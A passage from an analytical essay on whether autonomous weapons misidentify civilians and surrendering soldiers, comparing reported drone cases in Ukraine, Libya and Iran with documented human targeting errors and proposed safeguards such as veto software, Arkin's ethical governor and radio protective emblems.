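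It is also not entirely clear which drones the evidence came from. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone used in the deadly attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, though Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own.

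People therefore chose the petrol station and left the software to choose which object to attack there. The drone was autonomous under the test that the chair of the UN expert group gave in September, because it determined what to engage within a class of targets. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

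The three victims died because the drone flew into a building. As far as anyone has established, its software was searching for gas tanks and did not classify the victims as targets, so the case does not show a sensor mistaking civilians for combatants. Better recognition of people would have helped only if the drone had used it to detect bystanders and turn away, and neither Hindustan Times nor Meduza mentions such a check. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up gas tanks at a petrol station in a city, possibly killing more people.

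Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. Disguise is a reasonable way to protect a propane tank, but a civilian who tried to hide his outline might look like a camouflaged fighter to both soldiers and machines.

### Ten drones without a video link

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in 2026 that ten quadcopters had been deployed against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier in a "Terminator mode". He said they flew to a set area, searched it and attacked with no link to an operator. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed."

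The quadcopters sent back no video, so pilots flew ordinary drones over the area afterwards. They found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry, according to 24 Канал's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат*. The same article reports that nobody has published footage or other proof of the attack. OBOZ.UA's *Разработанный украинцами ИИ впервые в истории самостоятельно принял решение о ликвидации* reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there. The two sides were fighting hard over the area, so a shell or a piloted drone could have killed the same men. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the test as unconfirmed.

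Even if the account is true, nobody can say whether the soldiers were firing, lying wounded or holding up their hands when the drones arrived. If "everything it sees" describes the target profile literally, the software may not have misjudged them, because it was not programmed to distinguish soldiers who were fighting from those who had surrendered. The test would then resemble the cleared zone that Brehm criticised, where anyone present is a target. It would also raise Sparrow's question about a commander who sends a weapon that cannot recognise surrender.

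Kokhanovskyy says that his company has not repeated the trial. Ukrainian rules require a person to take the final decision to attack.

### Following a drone into captivity

Soldiers have surrendered to drones many times, but in the cases described in detail, a person was watching through the camera. In 2022 the Ukrainian army released a video telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. According to a summary by the security writer Bruce Schneier, carried on Vulners, the soldier makes eye contact with the drone, raises his arms and signals that he is ready to follow. The drone moves up and down a few metres, then flies at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs low, it returns to base, and the soldier stays where he is and signals to the replacement in the same way.

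This procedure partly answers Sparrow's point that most autonomous weapons could not take prisoners, because the drone leads the soldier to people who can. The soldier can also see from the drone's movement that the operator has understood him, and he confirms his surrender by following it. An operator who was unsure what his raised arms meant can wait to see whether he follows.

A surrendering soldier is most at risk when one drone replaces another. He has already surrendered to the first drone, but while he waits for the second he may be sitting in a trench with his arms down. The second drone's pilot can learn about him from the first pilot. An autonomous drone with no radio link would have to recognise his surrender from an image alone, and that image might show only a man in enemy uniform.

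DroneXL, a trade site, has covered surrenders to drones since 2023, when a conscript named Ruslan Anitin followed a small drone out of a trench. By August 2024, Ukraine was using drones with loudspeakers and microphones so that the two sides could talk. DroneXL reports that a Ukrainian hotline has arranged more than 4,000 surrenders through drone guidance, but doesn't explain how they were counted. The figure also excludes any soldiers killed because an operator missed their signal to surrender or didn't believe it.

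### A sign outside a dugout

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reconstructs the attack from the brigade's video and an interview with the operators. A flying drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines exploded at the entrance to a dugout. The dugout did not collapse completely, and the operators received an order to hit it again. As another robot approached, two surviving soldiers held out a piece of cardboard reading "We want to surrender" in Russian. The operators brought a small Mavic drone down to them. The soldiers followed it and lay on the ground where it led them. Infantry came in afterwards.

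People chose the dugout, ordered the second strike and read the sign. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, likewise describes a pilot controlling the machines from miles away. The report says the brigade's claim that this was the first such capture in history is hard to corroborate, but that doesn't affect who recognised the surrender. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the unit, told CNN that a human must always make the final decision, and asked how anyone could be sure that artificial intelligence would distinguish friend from foe.

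An autonomous robot whose software had learned only gestures would not have recognised the two soldiers' improvised written message. Software that could read would still have needed to get close. With the camera from the trench example, a letter 10 cm high would be two pixels tall at 50 m, the distance at which raised arms might first become recognisable. It would be ten pixels tall, perhaps enough to read, only at 10 m. A drone flying at 20 m/s would cover that remaining distance in half a second, while a slow ground robot would have more time. But a robot whose target profile was simply "dugout entrance" would not be looking for people or signs at all.

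### Later surrenders

In January 2026, three Russian soldiers, one of them wounded, came out of a shelter with their hands up in front of a Ukrainian ground robot, after piloted drones had attacked them. Operators of an aerial drone and of the robot watched their movements, according to Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam*. Zougla's *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδόθηκαν σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ μάχης* identifies the robot as a Droid TW-7.62, which has a remotely controlled machine gun and uses some artificial intelligence to detect and track targets.

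This case is closer to a test of recognition software than the Kharkiv case, because a program that detects people may have been running while the men raised their hands. Neither outlet reports what the program displayed. A tracker working as intended could have kept a box round each man throughout. The operator would then have had to know that the men in the boxes were no longer lawful targets.

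President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that unmanned machines alone had taken a Russian position and that its occupants had surrendered. He did not specify the operation, as 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points out. IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* describes the ground robots as remotely operated.

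In the largest and most recent claim, Ukraine says an operation using robots and explosive-laden armoured vehicles led to the capture of more than 250 Russians (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). Ukrainian forces dropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 km behind the Russian lines and controlled them from command centres. The army's video, which CNN could not verify, shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding the prisoners, some of whom say they had run out of food and drinking water. This is evidence that robots helped bring about a surrender, but not that a machine recognised or accepted one.

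The Kharkiv case shows that a camera on a drone or robot can capture enough for a person to recognise a surrender, at least at close range and when the soldiers make their intention very plain. An image can therefore contain the information needed to recognise a surrender, but these cases did not test whether software would interpret the same image correctly.

### A Korean sentry gun and a Turkish drone

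South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, is a common example of a machine that supposedly recognises raised arms as a sign of surrender and holds its fire. Wood's evidence that existing weapons can recognise surrender came from such guns.

Wood describes the feature but gives no test figures to show how well it works, such as how many people raised their arms, at what distances and in what weather, and how often the gun failed to register it. The setting also makes the gun's task easier, because its camera stays in one place and covers a strip of land that civilians are not supposed to enter. The manufacturer has also said that an operator, rather than the gun, decides whether to fire. If so, even a real case of the gun holding fire would not show whether the software or the operator had recognised the surrender.

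The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, owes much of its reputation to a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel described how forces of the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, in 2020. It listed the Kargu-2 among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" that the government forces used, and said these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

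The panel did not describe any particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose a person, or attribute any particular death to one, although many news stories about its report said that an autonomous weapon had killed a person for the first time. A weapon that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had a pilot at the time. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, has said that an operator must order each attack. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel's report doesn't contain evidence that would refute it.

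If a Kargu-2 did select retreating soldiers by itself, it would also have needed to distinguish those who were fleeing from those who were surrendering. A soldier who runs away has not surrendered and may still be attacked, but one who has thrown down his rifle and is walking towards the enemy with his hands up may not be. A drone pursuing a broken army would encounter both, sometimes in the same group, and the panel's account doesn't show whether the Kargu-2 could tell them apart.

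### The school in Minab

The American strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blame the humans who gather intelligence and maintain target lists, whereas critics quickly blamed artificial intelligence.

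The school stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had probably been on an American target list compiled over decades. Satellite images showed that someone had since added new walls and a separate entrance. Iranian business listings and other public information also showed the school. Analysts missed this or failed to add it to the database. People normally review each target again in the last day or two before a strike, but reviewers with outdated information who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry. Reviewers could have asked for a computer-vision program to look for changes, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had.

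On this account, the error lay in the stored description of the target, a fixed place that planners had chosen in advance. No sensor picked out the school or mistook the children for soldiers. A sharper camera would not have helped, because the satellite images already contained the clue. An autonomous weapon given the same coordinates would have hit the same building, even with perfect sensors. The strike is therefore very weak evidence about the toy-gun and surrender problems, which depend on what a sensor picks up in the last seconds.

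Albergotti goes further and argues that artificial intelligence would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That claim is harder to accept, because nobody has shown that a program would have detected the new walls and identified the site as a school from them. His sources also spoke within weeks of the strike, many of them anonymously.

### How much an empty record proves

None of these cases shows an autonomous weapon attacking a child or a surrendering soldier because its sensors misread them. This is not reassuring, because there have not been many autonomous attacks on people and no one has investigated them all.

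Autonomous attacks seem to have been rare until recently. In April 2026 The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cited a CSIS finding that humans still made all attack decisions. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which Bondar published the same month, reports that Russia's V2U drone lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and has been observed choosing targets independently in battle. Nobody has published a count of such attacks or of the people they hit.

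When a weapon does choose its own target, the evidence tends to be lost. An exploding drone can destroy the computer that held its last image and label, and without a radio link there is no copy elsewhere. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky to find intact, unencrypted modules. Even those would not show whether a dead man had raised his hands. Only a recording or a witness could establish that, and the witnesses closest to him may have died too.

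The side that launched the weapon may also be unable to find out whether it killed civilians. According to Digital Trends, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said his country's tests of autonomous weapons in Crimea had killed no civilians. Russia occupies Crimea, so Ukrainian investigators cannot go there to check.

Armed forces may also lose track of what software did in an attack that people approved. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when it was hit. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) recounts that a senior official had said machine learning helped to identify the targets. A military spokesperson first told the investigators that there was no indication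 that AI was used in the strike, but later said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described.

Al-Rawi seems to have been a bystander, so even if AI had picked out the car, his death would not be a case of software labelling a civilian as a target. His death does show why such a case could go unrecorded. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they had not examined the technology used to choose the targets.

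Public databases don't fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone selected and struck the petrol station, but people selected the station, and the drone hit an apartment building. The OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robots Capture Enemy Position Without Infantry* (2026) describes the robots in the April capture as acting "autonomously", but IntelliNews reported that they were remotely operated. A count of autonomous attacks based on such entries would be wrong.

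A rough calculation shows how little an empty record can prove. Suppose there have been *n* autonomous attacks on people, a share *e* of them hit someone the software had misread, and each such mistake has a chance *r* of leaving a public record. If the attacks are independent of one another,

chance of no recorded mistake = (1 − *er*)^*n*

The table gives the result for 20 attacks, with made-up values for the other two quantities.

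| Share of attacks that are mistakes | Chance of an empty record if every mistake leaves a trace | Chance if one mistake in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 12% |

If every mistake became public, 20 attacks with no reported mistakes would practically rule out an error rate of 25%. If only one mistake in ten became public, a weapon with that error rate would still be more likely than not to have no reported mistakes after 20 attacks. Even if all 20 attacks were mistakes, there would be about a one in eight chance that none became public.

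## The record of human misidentification

Human mistakes are much better documented than those of autonomous weapons, because soldiers usually survive to explain what they saw and armies sometimes investigate. This record matters in the debate about autonomous weapons because, if soldiers often mistake civilians for fighters, a weapon could make many mistakes and still do less harm than soldiers do.

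### Two thousand incidents

CNA, an American research organisation formerly called the Center for Naval Analyses, has studied more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. Most involved American and allied forces in countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) traces the harm to two main causes. In misidentification, attackers mistake civilians for a lawful target. In collateral damage, they attack their intended target and harm civilians near it. CNA divides these causes into twelve pathways, according to Devitt (2022). The table groups the main ones. CNA was not studying autonomous weapons, so the last column gives only the nearest equivalent for them.

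| Cause | What goes wrong | Nearest equivalent in an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Civilians look or behave like a threat | The detector labels a hoe as a rifle |
| Misidentification | Attackers attach correct information about a real target to the wrong people | The tracker swaps two people's identities |
| Collateral damage | Attackers don't know that civilians are inside a building, or miss someone walking into the area | The detector misses a child beside a lorry |
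| Collateral damage | The weapon misses, damages more than expected or sets off a second explosion | The same |
| Collateral damage | Commanders expect civilian deaths and judge them proportionate | The user accepts the weapon's expected mistakes beforehand |

About half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan were misidentifications. The US military had assumed that it was hitting valid targets and harming civilians nearby, and its attempts to reduce the harm between 2006 and 2008 failed because of such assumptions. More precise bombs do not protect a family that the crew has mistaken for fighters. A 2018 CNA report attributes about half of the civilian casualties, rather than half of the incidents, to misidentification. The two measures can differ a lot because an air strike usually harms more people than a rifle shot.

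The 2018 report gives examples similar to those of the hoe and the toy gun. In an area where coalition troops came under attack every day, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant.

Lewis and Ilachinski also describe a helicopter crew that avoided a mistake. The crew saw two people digging in a road that troops often used, and thought they might be laying a bomb. The crew did not have to shoot at once, so they flew around to look from another side and saw that the two were children. Averaging a detector's scores over more frames from the first angle would probably not have revealed that.

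In Iraq, soldiers at checkpoints and in convoys shot at drivers who did not slow down. US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties in this way in the first half of 2005. Drivers often couldn't see a soldier's wave through the dust, and some took a green warning laser as a signal to go. The soldiers could see that a car was still approaching but misjudged why. Human Rights Watch's worry that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine therefore also applies to people facing soldiers.

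Sometimes attackers match a description to the wrong object. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) recounts the October 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew of an AC-130 gunship had coordinates for the target and knew it was a T-shaped building. The coordinates led to an open field, but the crew found a T-shaped building 400 m away, which was the hospital. They fired 211 shells at it and the people around it, and 42 civilians died. The crew used the description "T-shaped building" much as a drone uses a target profile.

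These incidents come mainly from wars against insurgents and terrorist groups, whose members seldom wore uniforms. A war between regular armies would produce a different mix of errors. Lewis and colleagues find that American assessments have tended to underestimate civilian harm, so the record of incidents is probably incomplete.

### A convoy in Uruzgan

Early on 21 February 2010, American special forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, were waiting for daylight to capture a man responsible for a network of bomb-makers. They intercepted a message telling fighters to gather, hide their weapons and wait until the American gunship had gone. The intercept did not show where the speaker was. The crew of a Predator drone saw three vehicles driving south and decided that they were probably carrying the fighters.

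The drone's video showed vehicles and passengers, including at least one child, and the convoy turning onto a westbound road and moving away from the troops. The convoy's hostile purpose was inferred from the message. The ground commander believed the vehicles were close and about to attack, and ordered helicopters to strike them. Lewis and colleagues report that the strike killed 27 civilians, including four women and a child, and wounded 12.

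The intercepted message made the mistake unusually hard to correct, because if fighters have orders to hide their weapons, a convoy with no visible weapons can look as suspicious as one with visible rifles.

Lewis and colleagues say that the imagery analysts' observations reached the drone crew but not the troops on the ground. The transcript of the crew's conversations, which the US military later released, shows that when the analysts reported a possible child, crew members doubted that children would be out at that hour and complained that the analysts were quicker to call out a child than a rifle. But the crew did tell the ground force's air controller about two possible children. He asked whether they meant toddlers or teenagers, the crew settled on adolescents, and he replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Major General Timothy McHale, who led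 the official inquiry, blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the Predator crew.

A detector that kept a box marked "child" on the screen throughout the discussion would have helped only if the crew had believed it, and they had already rejected the same information from trained analysts.

### A white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for the next attacker. Drone crews followed a white car of a type that intelligence reports had mentioned. It stopped at a house the Americans suspected was an Islamic State hideout, and the driver handed over a black bag. Analysts saw containers in the car that they thought might hold explosives. When the car stopped at a home, commanders approved a strike.

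The driver worked for an American-funded aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including relatives who were walking towards the car. The military at first assessed the strike as a success.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated the strike and blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. He found no violation of the law. He said a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that Said also thought a lack of high-resolution video had contributed. Sharper video might have revealed the child sooner, but it would not have shown what was in the containers.

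The conclusion depended heavily on what analysts expected beforehand. Suppose that 80% of car bombers and 20% of ordinary drivers would have visible containers. Seeing containers then multiplies the odds that the driver is a bomber by four. This raises the probability from 0.1% to about 0.4% if analysts start from one chance in 1,000, and from 50% to 80% if they start from an even chance.

Evidence in the driver's favour should reduce the odds in the same way. If aid workers are four times as likely as bombers to stop at an aid office, seeing that stop would bring the 80% back down to an even chance. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. Lewis and Ilachinski, writing before the inquiry ended, point out that the military counted visits to suspected enemy locations but had no matching process for identifying civilian ones. If analysts collect only suspicious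 facts, they will suspect an innocent man more the longer they watch him.

### A white cloth in Gaza City

On 15 December 2023, three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors walked towards Israeli soldiers in Shuja'iyya, a district of Gaza City. Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz were shirtless, and one of them held a stick with a white cloth on it. According to the Israeli army's inquiry, published later that month, a soldier judged them a threat and opened fire, killing two. The third fled into a building and called for help. A battalion commander heard him, shouted to the troops to hold their fire and told him to come out. Two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him dead.

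The soldiers could see bare chests and a white cloth and could hear the third man's cries, but they inferred an attack or a trap. They had been fighting in an area full of ambushes and booby traps, and did not expect to meet hostages walking freely. A day earlier, a drone had filmed written pleas for help on a nearby building, which troops had also suspected of being a trap. The army concluded that the deaths were preventable.

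As civilians, the hostages were protected whether or not anyone recognised their signal. But they had made much the same signal that Wood expects from a surrendering soldier, close enough for people to see. Sparrow's warning about perfidy fits the case well, because the soldiers expected a trick and so rejected a sincere appeal. Software that recognised white cloths might have detected this one, but whether it then held fire would depend on how far its designers trusted the signal, and they might share the soldiers' suspicion.

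### Heller's objection to the ideal soldier

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics of these weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls negative emotions and reliably acts on his judgement. Decades of psychological research have found that bias, stress and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in danger. Some of these critics hold that killing by machine is wrong whatever its results, for example because a machine cannot suffer or risk its life. Others predict bad results because a machine lacks the understanding and compassion that they think the law requires. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will in time comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have or will.

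The incidents support Heller's description of soldiers but not the prediction about machines, because evidence that people make mistakes doesn't show that software makes fewer. Heller also relies on rapid improvement in sensors and software. That improvement may well continue, but the laboratory results for children show that systems can get better on average and still perform much worse for a particular group.

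In reply to another objection, he says that an autonomous weapon does not decide whom to kill, because it only executes targeting rules that people have given it. This also creates a difficulty for his own argument, because if that is true, those people's biases can enter the weapon through its rules. A target profile written by someone who expects anyone digging in a road to be laying a bomb would include the two children whom the helicopter crew spared.

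A machine's lack of fear would be an advantage in some cases, probably including Shuja'iyya. But the drone crews over Uruzgan and Kabul were in no danger from the vehicles they were watching, and they had hours to look. Their mistakes came more from expectation than from panic. A machine would not get tired during those hours, which might help it notice a child late in the watch, but it would still look for the wrong thing if its target profile were wrong.

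### Three standards for recognising surrender

Sparrow acknowledges that soldiers often fail to recognise surrender, and describes three standards that a machine might have to meet. People could disagree about how well a machine should do even if they agreed on how often soldiers fail.

Under the "empirical standard", a machine must do about as well as soldiers actually do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended this standard for distinguishing combatants from civilians. Under the "reasonable expectation standard", it must match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered. This is more demanding, because real soldiers are sometimes negligent or don't try. The standard of "perfection" requires close to 100% accuracy, on the grounds that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and that a machine's abilities have no obvious upper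 limit.

The choice of standard makes a large difference in practice. A machine that fired on the hostages would have done no worse than the soldiers present, but it would have failed the reasonable expectation standard if the army was right that the deaths were preventable. In the Australian experiment, cadets were predicted to shoot a person holding an odd-shaped camera in about two out of three clear clips. A machine that shot that person half the time would do better than the cadets, but few people would call it reliable.

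Sparrow thinks people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should favour the empirical standard, since any machine that meets it would do no more harm than the soldiers it replaces. In his view, people who think attackers owe something to each person they might kill should ask for at least reasonable effort. He does not choose between the standards.

The human performance against which autonomous weapons are judged can also improve. In Afghanistan, CNA's findings led to new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and then fell further. A machine that performed as well as soldiers did one year might therefore do worse than soldiers the next. It would be unreasonable to compare a new weapon with poorly briefed troops if briefing them better would save as many lives.

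*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a later article, argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source works predictably, but will attack a civilian transmitter if someone fires it in the wrong place. The article recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use traditional ones, rather than a machine with a soldier.

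This comparison is better because people choose where to send an autonomous weapon and maintain it. But the marine can clear a jammed rifle, while the user of an autonomous drone may be unable to correct it after launch. Good training can help the user keep the drone out of a village, but it can't help the drone recognise that a man raising his hands is surrendering, in a trench where the user was right to send it.

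The comparison also depends on which traditional weapon the drone replaces. The article likens clearing an enemy trench with autonomous drones to shelling it, and a shell can't recognise surrender either. The same drone might do much worse than an infantryman who would have looked into the trench.

### The same mistake in every copy

An average error rate also does not show how the errors are distributed. Soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and temperament, so one may hold fire where another shoots. Copies of the same software, given the same image and settings, normally produce the same label. If the software mistakes a certain kind of crutch for a rifle, every drone running that software will tend to make the same mistake.

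Suppose there are *N* encounters with civilians and the chance of a wrongful attack in each is *p*. The expected number of wrongful attacks is *Np*, however the errors are related. If every pair of encounters has the same correlation *ρ*, the spread around that number is

standard deviation = √(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*))

With 1,000 encounters and a 1% chance of error in each, the expected number of errors is ten. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about three, so a total far above ten would be rare. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32. Many deployments might then pass with hardly any mistakes while a few produce dozens or even hundreds, so a short trial could easily miss the flaw.

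A second check is also less useful when errors are correlated. If two observers each wrongly flag 10% of civilians, and their errors are independent, both will flag the same civilian only 1% of the time. Two identical copies of a detector with the same 10% error rate will make the same mistakes when viewing the same image, so requiring them to agree prevents none of these errors.

Human errors are not independent either. A bad rule can spread through an army, much as a bad model can spread through a fleet of weapons. The green lasers confused drivers at more than one checkpoint, and everyone who heard the intercepted message in Uruzgan could form the same expectation. Devitt summarises the political scientist Neta Crawford's argument that armies tend to blame individuals for civilian deaths, even though many of these deaths result from rules of engagement, training and standard procedures.

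The difference between humans and machines is one of degree, and it partly favours machines. In Uruzgan the analysts did see a child, and a soldier who doubts a rule can refuse to shoot, whereas drones running identical software all apply the same rule. But once engineers find a flaw, they can correct every drone with an update, while retraining an army takes much longer. Finding the flaw may take time, and drones that send back no video may repeat the mistake many times before anyone knows.

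### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The incidents CNA studied show how soldiers make mistakes but not how often. A finding that half of the incidents were misidentifications does not mean that soldiers misidentified half of the people they saw. For some operations, Lewis and Ilachinski have the share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011, this rate helped them warn commanders in Afghanistan that several kinds of operation were becoming more dangerous to civilians. But the rate leaves out every occasion when soldiers looked at civilians and correctly held fire.

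A list of incidents is not enough to calculate soldiers' false-positive rate, because the rate also depends on how many civilians they assessed. Suppose troops wrongly attack 50 civilians. Their false-positive rate would be 5% if they had assessed 1,000 civilians, but 0.1% if they had assessed 50,000. In the village with 20 fighters, 28% of a detector's flags would be right at the 5% rate, and 95% at the 0.1% rate.

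The evidence about machines has the opposite weakness. Testers know how many images they used, but the images mostly show pedestrians, actors or tanks. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same task:

| What to hold constant | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The scenes, including the share of fighters and children | Errors depend on who is in view and how visible they are |
| The sensor, the viewing time and any intelligence | A soldier on the ground can hear a call for help that a camera doesn't record |
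| The choice to wait, move or hold fire | The helicopter crew avoided a mistake by looking again |
| The definition of an error | A rifle may be real although the person carrying it is a civilian |
| The whole process, from briefing to attack | People reviewing a detector's labels may correct its mistakes or ignore its warnings |

Testers would also need to repeat the trial in several places and with several groups of soldiers, and report the worst results as well as the average. Otherwise they could miss a flaw that every copy of the software shares.

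The scenes must come from ordinary operations as well as disasters. Running a detector on the videos from Uruzgan and Kabul would be useful, but it could not show that the detector is better than people, because the people are already known to have failed in those cases. If testers used only scenes in which soldiers had wrongly fired, the soldiers would score zero, and a machine that tossed a coin would get about half of them right.

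## Engineering safeguards

Even if a weapon sometimes misidentifies people, safeguards might stop it from killing them. Proposals include software that cancels attacks, radio signals that mark protected people and places, and rules for holding fire when a target's identity is in doubt. Much of this work consists of designs, simulations and arguments, so it is easier to show which error a safeguard addresses than how often it would prevent that error.

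### Software that can only stop an attack

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) describes one of the simplest proposals, "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. People choose the target as usual, and a small program in the weapon checks for reasons not to strike, including the red cross and similar symbols, the stored locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and signs of surrender. If the program unexpectedly detects one of these in the area the weapon will affect, it overrides the order and follows a failsafe instruction, but it can't choose a different target.

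The veto addresses both mistakes in the original order and changes in the situation after the order was given. If a drone carried a program with this veto, a soldier who raised his hands four seconds after an operator launched the drone at his trench would have some protection.

Suppose commanders order 100 attacks, and in ten of them the target has surrendered by the time the weapon arrives. Veto software that detects 70% of surrenders stops seven of these ten attacks. The other three go ahead because the original order still stands. If the software also mistakes 5% of the other 90 targets for surrendering soldiers, it cancels four or five lawful attacks.

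If the orders stay the same, the veto can hardly make things worse for protected people. But commanders who trust it may give riskier orders. If they sent the weapon to places where 40 of the 100 targets had surrendered, it would kill 12 of those 40, two more than a weapon without a veto would have killed under the more cautious orders. The failsafe also adds a risk, because a missile that breaks off its attack has to come down somewhere, and Galliott and Scholz don't specify where.

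They argue that the technology already exists but report no test of the design. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the article, Scholz and Galliott concede that the recognition tasks range from easy to more difficult. A red cross on a roof is probably at the easy end, because its shape is fixed and it is meant to be visible. Avoiding a stored location requires no image recognition, only a correct list. A veto that relied on the same outdated database as the planners would not have saved the school in Minab. Surrender and wounds are at the hard end, so the veto would probably protect marked buildings much better than people.

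### The ethical governor

Galliott and Scholz contrast their veto, MinAI, with the ethical governor, a more ambitious program that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. MinAI checks a short list of reasons to stop an attack that people have ordered, while the governor judges whether each attack proposed by a robot's own control software is permissible.

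The system first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then compares these with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, or if no rule requires the attack. Otherwise, it looks for the combination of available weapon and release point that would do the least incidental harm. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, the robot is not allowed to fire.

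Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. With MinAI, a person would have had to decide before launch whether to accept that risk.

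The simulations show that the governor can apply its rules, but the simulator supplied the facts it applied them to. On a real battlefield, other software would have to identify the target and estimate how certain the identification was, and Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate recognition was a major assumption. The governor's rule for surrender is to treat the person as a non-combatant and tell friendly forces to take him prisoner, but it can apply this rule only after something else has recognised the surrender. If a detector labels the farmer's hoe as a rifle with a high enough confidence score, the governor will treat it as a rifle, even if it applies its rules correctly.

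Galliott and Scholz worry that complicated rules create more chances of a fatal error, especially when interests conflict. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, worries instead that a finite set of rules would block many legitimate attacks because real situations outnumber the rules. Neither Musandu nor Galliott and Scholz tested the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such a project, and he could not say whether the Defense Department intended to use it.

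### A radio signal from a hospital

A red cross on a roof protects a hospital only if the attacker sees it, and a weapon launched from far away may have no camera to detect it. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues propose markers that weapons could detect without a camera in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023). Most of the team work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg. A version of the proposal appeared in the International Review of the Red Cross as *A Next Generation Protective Emblem* (2024).

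In one design, a hospital sends out a radar signal. The weapon uses its own GPS position to locate the signal's source and checks a database for a protected site there. It then sends a radio request to an identification tag at the hospital, the kind shops and warehouses use to track goods. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off its attack and leaves the area.

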